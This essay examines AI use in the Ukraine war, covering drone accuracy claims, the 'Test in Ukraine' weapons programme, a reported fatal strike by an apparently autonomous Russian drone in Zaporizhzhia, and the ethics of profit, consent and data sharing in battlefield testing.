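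Some scholars doubt that AI tools make much difference to a war of attrition, in which each side tries to exhaust the other. Finabel (2024), a body that promotes cooperation between European armies, cites Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, and Goldfarb and Lindsay, for this view. The figure that counts most against it appears in War Room, where AI is said to have raised the accuracy of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones from 30–50 per cent to about 80 per cent. At the old rate, an army needs an average of between two and just over three drones for each hit. At 80 per cent it needs 1.25, a saving that would matter a great deal in a war of attrition.

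The origin of the 80 per cent accuracy figure is unclear, however, and War Room's sentence leaves out which drones and targets it covers and who counted the hits. The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. It could be correct but show little about accuracy at the front if it excludes drones lost to jamming on the way, or if it comes from a manufacturer's trial on parked vehicles. Until someone publishes the measurement, the figure is better read as a claim about what good systems can do than as an average for the war.

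Routine use is stronger evidence of change. UNITED24 Media reports that Vezha, a tool that spots targets in drone video, now runs on roughly 50,000 video streams and helps Ukrainian forces detect thousands of potential targets a month. Vezha is well past the experimental stage, though it still plays a supporting role.

In July 2025 weapons testing in Ukraine also became an official programme when Brave1, the Ukrainian government's platform for defence start-ups, launched "Test in Ukraine". The programme invites foreign manufacturers to try out drones, robots, missiles and lasers against Russian forces. According to Autonomy Global's *Ukraine War Becomes Live Test Bed for AI-Enabled Autonomous Weapons*, the manufacturer trains Ukrainian soldiers remotely, the soldiers use the product in combat, and the manufacturer gets detailed performance data. No test range can reproduce an enemy who is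 trying to defeat the product. But combat is poorly controlled as an experiment, because soldiers decide when a new weapon is worth the risk and conditions change from day to day.

The forecast that Ukraine would shape later wars looks right so far. *Australia Tests Vector AI Reconnaissance Drone Developed Using Ukrainian Battlefield Data* (Dubovyk, 2026) reports that the Australian Army tried the drone during exercises in Queensland. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) calls Ukraine the clearest case of a smaller war serving as a laboratory for AI-enabled warfare, and describes how China, Russia, Iran and North Korea share battlefield lessons and develop systems together. Nearly all the companies in the 2023 article were American firms helping Ukraine, but the next war may draw just as much on what Russia learned.

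### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times reported in August that the drone had been selecting its own target. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had sent it to that station, where its software was meant to identify propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching the tanks.

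Ukrainian officials and investigators infer the drones' autonomy from their equipment. Meduza reports that the drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that about six flew together without any of them transmitting. They contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small civilian computers that cost a few hundred dollars. One module was unencrypted, and experts found pictures of the terrain on it, along with code showing which kinds of object the system would attack. Nvidia confirmed that the newspaper's photographs showed its product and denied selling it in Russia. Three days before the strike, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported drones of the same type, the Molniya, over the city.

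This is strong evidence that Russia was using autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia, and somewhat weaker evidence that the drone that killed three people was autonomous. Officials showed reporters the wreckage of two other drones, but the fatal drone's wreckage does not appear in the New York Times article. The forensic findings also come from one side in the war.

If the account is right, this was a fully autonomous weapon, but the reported fault was in its steering, not its choice of target. A skilled pilot might have avoided the building and hit the propane tanks, possibly killing more people. Humans decided to attack a petrol station in a city, and a rule that only required a person to approve the final target would not have prevented the attack.

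Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop, which doesn't rule out earlier deaths inflicted by Ukraine. In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, from August 2026, Lucile Brizard retells an account that the drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy gave to New Scientist. He said that about two years earlier, ten Ukrainian drones with no connection to an operator had hit a couple of Russian soldiers and a truck near Bakhmut. His word is the only evidence for this. If he is right, CSIS was mistaken in 2024 when it found that nobody was yet using AI in fully autonomous modes on the battlefield.

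### Profit, consent and survival

Fontes and Kamminga call the paradox tragic but barely discuss who profits from the testing or who agreed to it. Foreign companies can profit by selling their products as "battle-tested", a practice that Project Ploughshares' *Ukraine’s battle-tested tech* criticises. There is also a market for the data. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine gives allies thousands of hours of battlefield footage* (2026) reports that Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia start-up, added half a million hours of Ukrainian combat video to its AI training library. RAIN, Kamminga's own company, later planned a platform for firms that want to work in Ukraine.

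Ukraine has taken an active part in becoming a testing ground. Mykhailo Fedorov, then its digital minister, wanted to make the country "the world's tech R&D lab", a phrase Project Ploughshares quotes from Bergengruen's *How Tech Giants Turned Ukraine Into an AI War Lab* (2024). The government raised the cap on drone makers' profits from 1 to 25 per cent and said it would not propose rules for AI in defence. It calls sharing data a "win-win" because partners get real data to train on and Ukraine gets better autonomous systems sooner.

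The main justification for testing AI in Ukraine is survival. Russia invaded, Ukraine has fewer people to lose, and a tool that finds a launcher an hour earlier may save a street from attack. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told Brizard that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". This is a good answer to the paradox Fontes and Kamminga describe between improving AI and ending the war, because Ukrainians who train a model to spot Russian guns hope to use it in this war, and perhaps to shorten it.

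Ukraine's need to survive justifies using a system that helps defend the country now. It does not by itself justify selling the footage abroad or testing a foreign company's prototype that Ukrainian soldiers would not otherwise want. Nor does it remove the duty to spare civilians, since the laws of war are meant to apply even when a country is fighting to survive.

Brizard reports that the Ukrainian defence ministry's rules forbid fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stage. But Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Hoskins considers the human check an illusion because operators are under pressure to defer to a faster machine. Two Ukrainian drone pilots quoted in War Room still want that check. One, Danylo of the 108th Territorial Defense Brigade,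 accepts AI help with aiming, but only after a person has identified the threat.

Consent is harder to establish than need. An elected government can agree to tests for its country, and a soldier can perhaps refuse a device that seems dangerous. The people the drones film have no such choice, including the Russians whose deaths become training examples. The same was true of the dead soldiers whose faces were run through Clearview's software, and of the three people in Zaporizhzhia who died in an experiment Russia was running on them.

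Ukraine could use its control of the data to set conditions for those who train models on it, such as a ban on resale or on use in fully autonomous weapons. Keeping the footage on a secure platform protects it but does much less to control a finished model, which a company could install in a drone for another war.
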